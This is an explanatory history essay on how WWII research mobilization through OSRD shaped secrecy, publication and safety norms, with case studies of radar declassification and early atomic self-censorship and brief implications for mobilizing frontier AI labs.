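# How wartime research mobilization changed openness and safety in later technology, and what it suggests for AI

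## What was wartime research mobilization, and which norms did it change?

During the Second World War, the governments of the main belligerents mobilized civilian science, redirecting researchers, money and institutions to urgent national-security goals. Physicists built radar sets and then the atomic bomb, mathematicians worked on codes and gunnery, and chemists worked on explosives, poison gas and antimalarial drugs. Much of this research was done in crash programmes, which accept high cost and risk to get a result by a deadline. In the United States, most of the civilian work ran through one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1941.

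Mobilization changed what researchers could disclose and publish, where they could work, and how much danger they had to accept. Only some of these effects outlasted the war. Which ones did, and why, is the best available evidence of what a similar mobilization of artificial intelligence research might do.

### Openness before 1940

Sociologists still start from a wartime essay, Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), when they describe the norms scientists thought they should follow. It named four. "Universalism" means judging claims by impersonal tests and opening careers to anyone with talent. "Communism", in a non-political sense, means treating findings as common property. "Disinterestedness" means accepting the scrutiny of fellow experts, which keeps self-interest in check, and "organized skepticism" means withholding belief until the evidence is in. Merton called secrecy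 the antithesis of communism. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist, was admired for his talent but drew some disapproval for keeping important discoveries to himself. Merton explained the norm of sharing by incentives as much as by morals. Discoverers own nothing but the credit, which they get only by publishing, so both ambition and duty lead them to share their findings.

Merton inferred these norms from what scientists praised and condemned. He did not count how often they withheld results, so his essay documents their ideals but is weak evidence of what they did. He also recorded the largest exception, industry, which treated technology as private property. In 1897 a US court held that an inventor could keep an invention from the public altogether. Some scientists, including Einstein, patented their work to make sure that the public could use it.

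The armed services were the other exception, though a small one. The US Navy had run its own research laboratory since 1923 and experimented there with radio detection. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of OSRD first published just after the war, reports that few outstanding scientists joined such laboratories in peacetime. The laboratories offered less pay and freedom than industry or the universities. The federal government also funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, so it had little control over what professors did with their results.

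### How the wartime system worked

In June 1940, as German armies overran France, Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Bush was an electrical engineer and the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. The committee's eight members decided at the outset to buy research from universities and companies instead of doing it themselves. A year later Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. The OSRD also handled engineering development and included a Committee on Medical Research.

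*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) gives the fullest modern account of how research projects were proposed and approved. An idea could come from one of NDRC's specialist sections, the Army or Navy, or an Allied government. The section turned it into a plan with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted at its weekly meeting and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve urgent requests immediately. Medical proposals instead came from individual laboratories and went up to expert committees, which gave each one a letter grade. Bush's first condition was that a project should help win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rocketry, and fundamental research mostly had to wait.

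To find contractors, the committee wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities, and then in more detail to fifty institutions with strong research facilities. Its staff compiled the answers into a directory they nicknamed "the Bible". They chose contractors for speed and quality, not for cost or fairness between regions. Work often began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract stated a problem to investigate and a deadline for the final report. Scientists were free to choose their methods, but the final report went to the committee instead of a journal.

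Patents caused more trouble, because NDRC's first clause let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. After long negotiation, NDRC offered a "long form" clause, which gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a free licence for military use. The original "short form" stayed in force at the big university laboratories and in medicine. Contracts on atomic fission began with the long form, but OSRD converted them to the short form once a bomb looked possible. Even in wartime, companies with know-how the government needed could evidently bargain over terms until the stakes became very high.

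Neither working scientists nor science students were exempt from the draft, according to Stone's *Student Draft Deferment and US Higher Education*. Thousands of experts did get deferments, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, but employers had to argue for them. *A New Deferment Procedure for Mathematicians* (1943) advised employers to appeal within ten days of a local draft board's decision. If the appeal failed, employers were to make sure themselves that the case reached the federal employment office and then the National Roster, a register of specialists.

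Secrecy made it awkward to argue for draft deferments. *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes OSRD officials trying to convince sceptical local draft boards that a young man was irreplaceable without revealing what he did. In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director of the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote instead that even the laboratory assistants there understood the nature of the problem, so drafting them would send men with atomic secrets to the front, where the enemy might capture them. The difficulty seems to have gone away by October, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Army's atomic bomb programme, authorized automatic deferments, though he had to let officials know that a large secret project existed.

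### Classification, clearance and compartmentalization

Before starting work for NDRC, everyone had to undergo a check by government investigators, take an oath and sign a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. These steps amounted to a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, given after a background check. Classification is a legal marking that limits who may see information and makes disclosing it punishable. Compartmentalization restricts access further by giving each cleared worker only the information needed for their own task.

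In May 1943, for example, OSRD handed its atomic contracts to the Army. From then on, Baxter records, only three people in the agency had clearance for the atomic project: Bush, his deputy James Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman. Even a trusted colleague who handled secret radar papers had no right to know anything about it.

Baxter, OSRD's own historian, judged its security record "admirable", but his book also contains evidence that secrecy did harm. In February 1942 an Army representative warned the Secretary of War that secrecy, together with the speed of development, had kept important officers of the General Staff, which planned American strategy, unaware of new inventions. In Baxter's telling, secrecy did more harm in Japan, because its Army and Navy distrusted civilian scientists and refused to give them enough information to work with.

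### The scale of the effort

OSRD spent over $536 million, equivalent to more than $9 billion in 2022, through more than 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat estimate that this was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously invested in research. The agency never had more than about 1,500 people, because the tens of thousands of scientists worked for its contractors. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's work had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, home of the main radar laboratory (the Rad Lab), received 23 percent of the money, and ten universities together received over 60 percent.

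Fission was one of dozens of OSRD programmes, and not the largest, although many people equate wartime research with the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that built the atomic bomb. The figures below, from Gross and Sampat, cover a selection of OSRD's programmes.

| OSRD programme | Contract authorizations ($ million) | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 104.5 | 1943–47 |
| Rockets | 85.2 | 1943–47 |
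| Subsurface warfare | 33.9 | 1943–47 |
| Proximity fuzes (which explode a shell near its target) | 26.4 | 1940–47 |
| Radio coordination, including radar jamming | 26.3 | 1943–47 |
| All medical research | 24.7 | 1941–47 |
| Atomic fission, before the Army took over | 18.1 | 1940–43 |

The figures cover different periods, and the one for fission excludes all later Army spending, so the table shows the breadth of OSRD's portfolio but not the cost of the bomb.

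OSRD's output suggests that wartime secrecy varied by field. Its contractors produced more than 10,000 technical reports and about 2,500 scientific articles. The articles came mainly from medical research, which had less than 5 percent of the budget. Doctors kept publishing, while weapons researchers wrote reports for official readers. Part of that gap would exist in peacetime, since engineers publish less than physicians anyway.

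### Four norms, and what would count as a lasting change

Before 1940, the discoverer or the employer normally decided whether to keep a piece of knowledge secret. The war changed this norm lastingly if the government kept a power to impose secrecy and continued to use it after the emergency. One possible example dates from 1940, when Congress allowed the patent office to issue secrecy orders, which withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) notes that the office still has this power. Its survival is weak evidence of a lasting change if officials seldom use it.

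Publication and secrecy overlap but are separate matters, because an unclassified result can still be published years late or not at all. In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could make its wartime contributions to science known to the world as soon as security allowed; the Office of Scientific Research and Development (1945) quoted the question in its reply. Roosevelt evidently expected the silence to end. The change was temporary if researchers then published the backlog and resumed publishing in journals, but lasting if they came under a standing duty of prepublication review, in which a government body checks a paper before it may appear.

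Merton's norm for careers is that they should depend on talent alone. The war moved people between employers, cities and fields, and by 1945 the Rad Lab's staff came from sixty-nine academic institutions. If people went home to their old subjects afterwards, this was only a temporary disruption. A lasting change would mean that clearances, military money or wartime connections still decided who got which post and what they studied there.

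Merton's norms did not include safety. Here, safety means how much hazard to workers, test subjects and bystanders a programme accepts for the sake of speed, and whether anyone independent can check. Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, found that OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths in its work by the end of May 1943. The federal compensation law did not cover scientists on university payrolls, and four families had to wait for a special act of March 1944. Two months later, a flamethrower exploded during a test and killed four men. Investigators found poor welding, an unsound design and a failure to meet industry standards. An OSRD memorandum nevertheless attributed the explosion to the ordinary risks of dangerous research "performed at an accelerated pace".

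These cases show that people could use urgency to excuse dangerous practices, but showing that war research was deadlier than comparable peacetime work would require accident rates from before the war. Wartime research could also have made later work either less safe or safer, because laboratories might have kept their tolerance for risk, or the accidents might have led to permanent rules and people to enforce them.

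### Separating the war from the Cold War

These changes are hard to attribute to wartime mobilization alone, mainly because military research continued with little interruption after the war. While OSRD was preparing to close, the secretaries of War and the Navy welcomed a new Research Board for National Security. Time reported that its purpose was to prevent a letdown in weapons research before Congress created a permanent agency. Soon after the war, according to Time, the military was ready to spend $135 million to $175 million on research, whereas all US universities together had spent about $30 million a year before the war. A physicist who needed a clearance in 1950 might have needed it because of habits formed under OSRD, fear of the Soviet Union, or both.

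One way to separate the war's effects from the Cold War's is to compare places or fields that went through the same war but had different experiences of the Cold War. Gross and Sampat did this for regions. Areas with heavy OSRD research produced more inventions for decades afterward, and the effect does not seem to depend on how many government-funded patents they produced after the war. This suggests that the war itself was the cause. But Gross and Sampat call the evidence preliminary, and it concerns where invention happened, not whether outsiders could read about it.

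The effects of the war and the Cold War are also hard to separate conceptually. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens 1994) traces the uncontrolled growth of postwar military research, and the weakness of civilian oversight, to Bush's contract system. If that is right, the war had its effects partly through the Cold War, and an analyst who subtracts the Cold War's influence will understate what mobilization did. Other historians whom Owens cites place the origins before 1940, in the growing universities and industrial laboratories of the interwar years. A reasonable working rule is to credit the war with practices that were in place by 1945 and survived in much the same form, and to credit the Cold War with those that needed new laws or new money. The 1946 law on atomic secrets does not fit clearly into either group.

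### How far OSRD generalizes

Gross and Sampat think that people who invoke wartime science usually cite the Manhattan Project when OSRD would be a better guide to a crisis with many urgent problems at once. The Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer, while OSRD pursued many goals for several military customers, with central direction and scattered laboratories.

Lessons from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the US wartime research agency, may not fully apply today. Much of the evidence comes from participants, who had their own policy aims when they wrote the agency's history. OSRD could draw on hundreds of capable firms and dozens of universities, whereas the United States now has thousands of such firms and nearly 300 research universities. Vannevar Bush, who led OSRD, warned against carrying wartime methods over into peace. OSRD's customers were also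 armed forces, mostly American, which could order equipment into use, while private parties do much of the work of adopting and implementing solutions to problems such as climate change or Covid-19.

This last difference probably matters most for AI. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind own the most capable models and already sell them to the public. A government that mobilized these companies would be taking over part of a working market, whereas Bush was mostly creating technologies that had no civilian customers yet.

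## How was radar kept secret, and how did it become public?

Radar was one of OSRD's largest programmes and is the clearest case of a wartime secret that became public knowledge. The armed services kept it secret until Japan surrendered in August 1945. The government then put an official account on sale for 15 cents, and by 1953 engineers could buy a 28-volume set of textbooks on how to build radar.

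A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. An echo from a ship 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths of a second. The set finds the ship's direction by sending the pulses in a narrow beam. For an antenna of a given size, shorter waves make a narrower beam, so much of the wartime work went into microwaves, which are radio waves a few centimetres long.

### Separate secrets before 1940

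Teams in the United States, Britain, France and Germany secretly and independently built working detection devices during the 1930s, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, the official account of August 1945. They could do so because the principles were already public. Heinrich Hertz had shown in 1886 that solid objects reflect radio waves, and a German engineer patented a ship detector in 1904. In 1925 two American physicists, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, used radio pulses to measure the height of the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves. Researchers in every country adopted their method. Governments could therefore keep only the engineering and the military purpose secret.

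Commercial laboratories also made public some of the ideas behind radar. In 1933 three Bell Telephone scientists published an article on detecting aircraft with radio waves. The US Navy's radar group responded by filing for a patent to protect its own claim, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*. The radio manufacturer RCA showed engineers at a 1934 meeting that metal objects reflect microwaves. RCA's magazine Radio Age later explained that the company gave the work no publicity once the Army took an interest in detecting aircraft and ships.

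Few people in the armed forces knew about radar. When the Navy tested a new set on the battleship *New York* in early 1939, it told the sailors as little as possible, so they named the strange antenna the "flying bedspring", according to D. K. Allison's history for the Naval Research Laboratory. At Army manoeuvres in the autumn of 1940, even generals could not approach the radar unless they were directly involved in operating it. Karl Compton, the president of MIT and a member of NDRC, recalled this in Henney's *Index* (1953), the last of the 28 volumes.

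It is harder to tell whether secrecy slowed American radar. A Pentagon study, *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), attributes the American lag behind Germany and Britain partly to compartmentalized research without central direction. The Joint Board claimed there had been a "complete exchange of information between the services" from the early 1930s, but it was writing on behalf of both services. Money and urgency mattered too. The Navy's laboratory received its first funds specifically for radar, $100,000, in 1935. By that autumn the British, who feared German bombers, had settled the main features of a chain of coastal warning stations.

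The Navy's dealings with RCA are similarly ambiguous. In 1937 the Navy disclosed its results to the company and ordered a competing set, but the two laboratories exchanged little after that. When both sets went to sea in 1939, RCA's detected large ships at 5 to 7.5 miles, while the Navy's own set, which cost less than half as much, detected them at more than 10. Allison's history attributes the shorter range of RCA's set to a rushed design, so poor communication is at most part of the explanation.

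### The Tizard Mission

In September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, who had chaired the British government's committee on air defence research, led a technical mission to Washington to exchange military secrets. His team visited the Army and Navy laboratories and the manufacturers working on radar, and each side disclosed what it had achieved.

The most valuable thing the British brought was the cavity magnetron, which a group at the University of Birmingham had developed. This vacuum tube whirls electrons in a magnetic field to produce powerful pulses of microwaves. Only microwaves could form a sharp beam from an antenna small enough for an aircraft, and earlier tubes produced only about a hundredth of the power that microwave radar needed.

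TIME's *Science* (1945) later described how the device reached Bell Telephone Laboratories. A British engineer came ashore in Manhattan with a small black bag, met a Bell engineer and went with him to a cinema. They delivered the bag the next day, once satisfied that no spies had followed them.

The mission also proposed that the Americans develop two microwave radars, one for night fighters and one for aiming anti-aircraft guns. NDRC's microwave committee accepted both projects and looked for a university to run a new laboratory. MIT agreed in October. Alfred Loomis, the financier and amateur physicist who chaired the committee, chose the name "Radiation Laboratory" to suggest nuclear physics and conceal the lab's real subject, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

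### How the Rad Lab worked

About fifteen physicists gathered at MIT on 10 November 1940. Their director, Lee DuBridge, recalled in Henney's volume that most had never heard of microwaves or of detecting aircraft by radio, so they began by copying the British. By mid-January they had a crude radar set working on a roof. The staff grew to over 400 by the attack on Pearl Harbor and just under 4,000 by the end of the war. By then the laboratory had worked on about 100 models of radar.

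DuBridge organized the laboratory so that some divisions developed components, such as magnetrons and receivers, while others combined them into complete radars for particular military uses. All the groups kept in close contact. A team designing a bombing radar had to know what the component groups could currently make and what bomber crews needed, so strict compartmentalization would have slowed it down. DuBridge remembered "friendly cooperation" as the laboratory's most essential feature. He was probably describing his own laboratory kindly, but its division of labour could hardly have worked without cooperation.

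The staff knew much less about military plans. Compton, DuBridge and Loomis sat on a radar committee that tried to predict what equipment the forces would need. They imagined an American landing in North Africa and an advance through Italy, and asked at each stage whether radar could help. Compton wrote that they had no information about any such actual plan.

Many people outside the laboratory shared in its technical secrets. In June 1941 the Rad Lab sent a night-fighter radar to England for trials. Its transmitter was more powerful than the British one but its receiver was worse, so engineers combined the best parts into a set that outperformed both. In 1943 the Rad Lab opened a branch on the grounds of the main British radar laboratory at Malvern. In the United States, the National Defense Research Committee's radar division placed 137 contracts with 18 academic and private research institutions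 and 39 companies, although the Rad Lab received about 80 percent of the money, according to the committee's 1946 summary report. The armed services and most of the important manufacturers kept liaison staff at the laboratory.

Despite this openness, the Rad Lab was not a normal research institution. DuBridge admitted that long-range research always struggled against the pressure to finish equipment. NDRC therefore kept equipment problems away from a smaller group at Columbia University, which was developing magnetrons for wavelengths of about 1 centimetre.

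Most of the early scientists were also on loan. MIT had negotiated one-year leaves of absence with their universities, which by the spring of 1941 wanted to know whether their staff were coming back. Congress had not yet approved the next year's funding, so MIT guaranteed half a million dollars of salaries and John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed another half million. Scientists who expected to return to university posts had a strong reason to want to be able to publish what they had learned.

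### What came out within days and months

During the war, the Army and Navy allowed what TIME's *Army & Navy* called a "quick peek" at radar. The magazine could describe the echo principle and report that Britain and Germany had similar devices, but little else.

The full announcement came as the war ended. The Joint Board, which released scientific information for OSRD and the War and Navy Departments, dated its report 15 August 1945. MIT Libraries' *Year 85* (2011) notes that this was the day Japan's surrender was announced. The report gives equipment deliveries up to 1 July and treats the war as still in progress, so the board must have prepared it while the fighting continued. The report explains pulses, beams and displays in plain language, describes the magnetron, and puts the radar equipment delivered to the Army and Navy at about $2.7 billion.

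Journalists and scientists quickly published their own accounts. By 20 August, TIME had explained the parts of a radar set and reported that the United States had spent 50% more on radar than on the atomic bomb. In September, Sir Robert Watson-Watt, who had led the early British work, published an account in the magazine *Discovery*, available online as *British Radar in WW2*. Shunaman (1945) wrote in *Radar*, an article for the hobbyist magazine *Radio-Craft*, that radar was "no longer a (complete) secret".

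Countermeasures, the methods of blinding or deceiving enemy radar, stayed secret for another three months. They were closely tied to military operations and intelligence, and anyone who understood them could use them against American radar. Even so, the government released much of the story on 29 November 1945, in the Joint Board's *Electronics Warfare* (1945). The board explained that a radar set gives away its position by transmitting, and that a weak radio signal can drown out its weaker echoes. It also described "Window", strips of foil that Allied aircraft dropped in bundles. A few thousand strips of the right length weighed less than two ounces and returned the same echo as a bomber.

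The next day The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Radio Research Lab Developed Countermeasures Against Enemy Defenses* (1945) told students that some 800 people had worked in a wing of their biology building and developed more than 150 devices. They had tested jammers on the Rad Lab's radars a mile away and once accidentally blocked the Boston police radio for half an hour.

The technical papers on countermeasures came out at different times. In December 1945 a government catalogue listed a report by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (1945) on radio countermeasures as "no longer confidential". A separate declassification programme later released *NRL Radio Countermeasures Problems* (Boothby, 1945), a June 1945 compilation of the Navy laboratory's work.

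### The Publication Board

Press releases described what radar did, but engineers needed the technical reports. In June 1945, with the war against Japan still going on, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9568. It created the Publication Board, a committee of cabinet members chaired by the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion. Agencies had to give the Director any classified research he asked for, and he could recommend its release even if the agency that had classified it objected. The Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy made the final decision. The President could also exclude a whole field from review, and this exception was broad enough to cover atomic research.

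In late August Truman signed Executive Order 9604, which extended the board's work to scientific and industrial information from enemy countries. In *The Publication Board*, an April 1946 article for librarians, Shaw estimated that the board now faced tens of thousands of tons of paper. A hundred camera teams would have needed more than fifty years to microfilm ten thousand tons. No catalogue existed, and he thought much of the material might be worthless.

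The board therefore redefined publication and printed very few reports. For most, it published a short abstract in a weekly bulletin, placed the original in a government library and sold copies at cost. Companies and researchers could decide for themselves which reports they wanted. By mid-December 1945, the board had also arranged for more than 400 publications to go to libraries across the country.

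This system continued after the emergency. *The 'PB' Collection* (Green, Hull and Scala, 2002) describes it as the government's first effort to distribute a wide range of federally sponsored research, and traces it through several successors to today's National Technical Information Service. The Library of Congress holds 160,000 of the reports on paper. Not all of these were American war secrets, because the collection also includes captured documents and later federal research.

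### Writing it down before the laboratory closed

According to a National Academies Press history, the armed services knew that OSRD would end automatically with the war and worried about keeping the help of top scientists. The Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945. OSRD lasted until 31 December 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. OSRD's approaching closure forced its leaders to decide who would take over five years of results before the people who understood them left.

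Bush wrote in his 1968 foreword to Baxter that OSRD reported all its secret material in detail to the armed services before it dissolved. NDRC's share filled about seventy volumes of technical summaries. The radar volumes included a manual on military airborne radar sets and a guide to about 2,000 laboratory reports, which readers with access could obtain on microfilm.

The public part became the Radiation Laboratory Series. Isidor Rabi, the laboratory's associate director, proposed it in the autumn of 1944, when the war in Europe seemed nearly over. Hard fighting that winter delayed the plan, and work began in earnest in June 1945 under the physicist Louis Ridenour. He recalled in Henney's volume that progress was slow at first because the staff cared more about finishing their radars than describing them. OSRD set aside $500,000 to keep the editorial office open for six months after the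 laboratory closed. The work was expected to need about 75 typists and 100 draftsmen at its peak. Some authors postponed or gave up fellowships, professorships and industrial jobs to stay and write.

Ridenour had no model for publishing a secret government laboratory's work commercially. The Government Printing Office agreed that a private publisher would be faster, and McGraw-Hill signed a contract in November 1945. Royalties went to the Treasury, which had received $132,367 by January 1953. McGraw-Hill also agreed to hold its copyright for only ten years.

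A joint committee of the Army, Navy and Army Air Forces first reviewed the outline of each volume for security clearance. Editors removed doubtful topics or established that they covered only unclassified material. The committee then checked the finished manuscripts against those decisions. Ridenour found the process much less troublesome than usual, presumably because authors learned before writing what they could not say. The committee's job was also easier than it would have been a year earlier, because the services had declassified a great deal of technical material at the end of 1945.

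The first volumes of the Series appeared in 1947. The Series covered British and industrial research as well as the Rad Lab's. Its main known omission was HARP, a family of artificial materials for camouflaging equipment by absorbing radar waves. The editors left it out for security reasons, and NDRC described it in a volume marked SECRET, which is now unclassified. Tens of thousands of OSRD documents are open at the Library of Congress, according to *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*, but we can't tell from the collection how many others remain closed.

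Radar seems to have become so public because it had many civilian uses. In the same National Defense Research Committee report, Bush and Conant welcomed its use in industry, transport, communications and science. They contrasted it with research on submarine warfare, which interested fewer people and remained largely classified. That research filled more than twenty volumes of the restricted summaries. The two fields were treated differently even though the same agency oversaw both and wound them down on the same schedule.

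### Patents, credit and the missing history

Concerns about credit and patents, as well as security, were obstacles to publicizing radar. Dozens of companies and government laboratories had contributed to it, and many wanted recognition or had patents to protect. During the war, Radio Age said that RCA would give its engineers full credit once secrecy ended. Truman's order allowed the Publication Board's chairman to recognize individual contributions, but "without creating substantive rights". When TIME explained who had invented radar, it named Americans at several institutions and included British, German, Japanese and French claims.

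These disputes can hardly have delayed the August 1945 report, which the Joint Board issued as the war ended, but they had more effect on detailed accounts. Every volume of the Series had to pass a patent review as well as a security check, because officials feared that a wrong statement about who had invented something, or when, could weaken the government's patents. This concern was separate from secrecy orders.

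Historian of science Henry Guerlac joined the Rad Lab in 1943 to write its official history. OSRD planned to publish the book through Little, Brown with its other histories, and a draft was ready by 1947. It was not published until 1987, in two volumes totaling 1,255 pages. Until then, a few libraries held it as loose pages. Unlike a technical textbook, the history had to say who invented what first. Skolnik explained in *Detecting Radar's Development*, his review of the book, that some inventors had stopped publication because they feared for their patent rights.

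The book may have gone unpublished for other reasons too. In 1953 DuBridge said only that no "mechanism" for publishing it was available. OSRD, which had planned the book, no longer existed. The American Institute of Physics catalogue entry for *Radar in World War II* describes one copy as the uncut and "now declassified" version, so security must have restricted at least part of the text. Still, Skolnik's explanation is the most specific, and it fits the precautions officials took with the Series. Private owners of knowledge could evidently withhold it long after the government had lost interest in keeping it secret.

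### From radar to nuclear magnetic resonance

Green and colleagues credit NDRC's radar research with contributing to microwave spectroscopy, the transistor, nuclear magnetic resonance and the microwave oven. They are librarians describing their own collection, and their list is generous. It also does not show how the knowledge spread.

Radar work soon helped physicists detect nuclear magnetic resonance. Atomic nuclei in a magnetic field absorb radio waves of a particular frequency, but the effect is so faint that detecting it required sensitive receivers. Radar engineers had spent five years learning to pick weak echoes out of noise. In December 1945, Edward Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound detected the resonance in paraffin wax at Harvard. Each of them wrote or co-wrote a volume of the Radiation Laboratory Series, but none of the volumes had appeared by then. Chemists now use the resonance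 to work out the structure of molecules, and hospitals use it in MRI scanners.

In this case the knowledge reached civilian science through the people who had developed it. They could work without the books, but they needed permission to use what they knew and discuss it openly. The books mattered more to people who had not worked at the laboratory. In Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022), an engineer recalls his company buying the complete Series in the late 1980s. He didn't see how volumes about vacuum tubes and mechanical computers could help a modern radar firm, but was surprised to find that they were still useful in practice.

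## Why did secrecy about the atomic bomb outlast the war?

Radar became public within a few years of the war, but about half of the information on American nuclear weapon technology was still secret in 1993, even though OSRD had run both programmes early in the war. Atomic secrecy began in 1939, when physicists started keeping secrets on their own initiative rather than on government orders.

### Szilard's attempt of 1939

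An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money from his patent, and found secrecy alien to science. They were right that the mechanisms he was then considering would not have worked.

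News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

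On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led fission research in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed with no cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

By mid-March the Paris and Columbia groups had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. The Paris group had just published its result in *Nature*, but nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission,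 which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's group a fuller plan on 31 March. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The plan protected scientific credit, which Merton later identified as the main incentive to publish. Two prominent British physicists promised support, the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to take part, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the secret would be kept.

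Joliot refused. The official American history, Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes this to a single letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot's collaborators later gave Weart more reasons:

- Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia instead of from Fermi or Bohr.
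- They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and feared losing the money to develop it if others published first.
- They expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

An American news service had also wrongly reported that the French discovery only confirmed work already announced in Washington. Joliot's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained that the Washington physicists had seen a different, harmless effect and that they had promised to withhold future papers. Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

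On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led a British physicist to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to two ministries.

Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success", but that probably overstates how close it came. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) points out that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. French silence would have caused some delay, but fission was already public, so German physicists could have made the same measurement.

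### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly carried on. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He saw that silence harmed young physicists more than established ones, and suggested paying them extra to compensate. The government's uranium committee did nothing, though an admiral at its April 1940 meeting suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

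Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit ran its subcommittee on uranium. Journal editors sent him papers that might be sensitive, he circulated them to the other members, and he told the editors whether to print them. He also told editors he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and some acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

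This prepublication review had no law or official clearance behind it. In a telephone interview decades later (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled that he had simply chosen people he trusted. Szilard, who had campaigned longest for secrecy, was not among them because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

Events in June 1940 helped Breit. Two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, without realizing that it was a step towards a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Meanwhile, the French army was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Within weeks Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission. Smyth reports that the committee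 soon had almost nothing to read, because most physicists had gone into war work.

### Did the silence work?

Weart's best evidence that it did concerns carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found few enough to make graphite, a form of carbon, a promising moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

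In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than the Americans had. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth's *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) makes that much less likely. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite really was too impure. It contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, while the American samples contained 1.4 to 3.4. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The German Army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically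 impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of clean American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, and needed its other coke for steel.

Fermi's figure was also unreliable. Park and colleagues attribute it to flaws in the experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave a value more than 60 percent higher. Publishing it might have led Bothe to suspect his sample sooner, but could not have supplied Germany with pure graphite.

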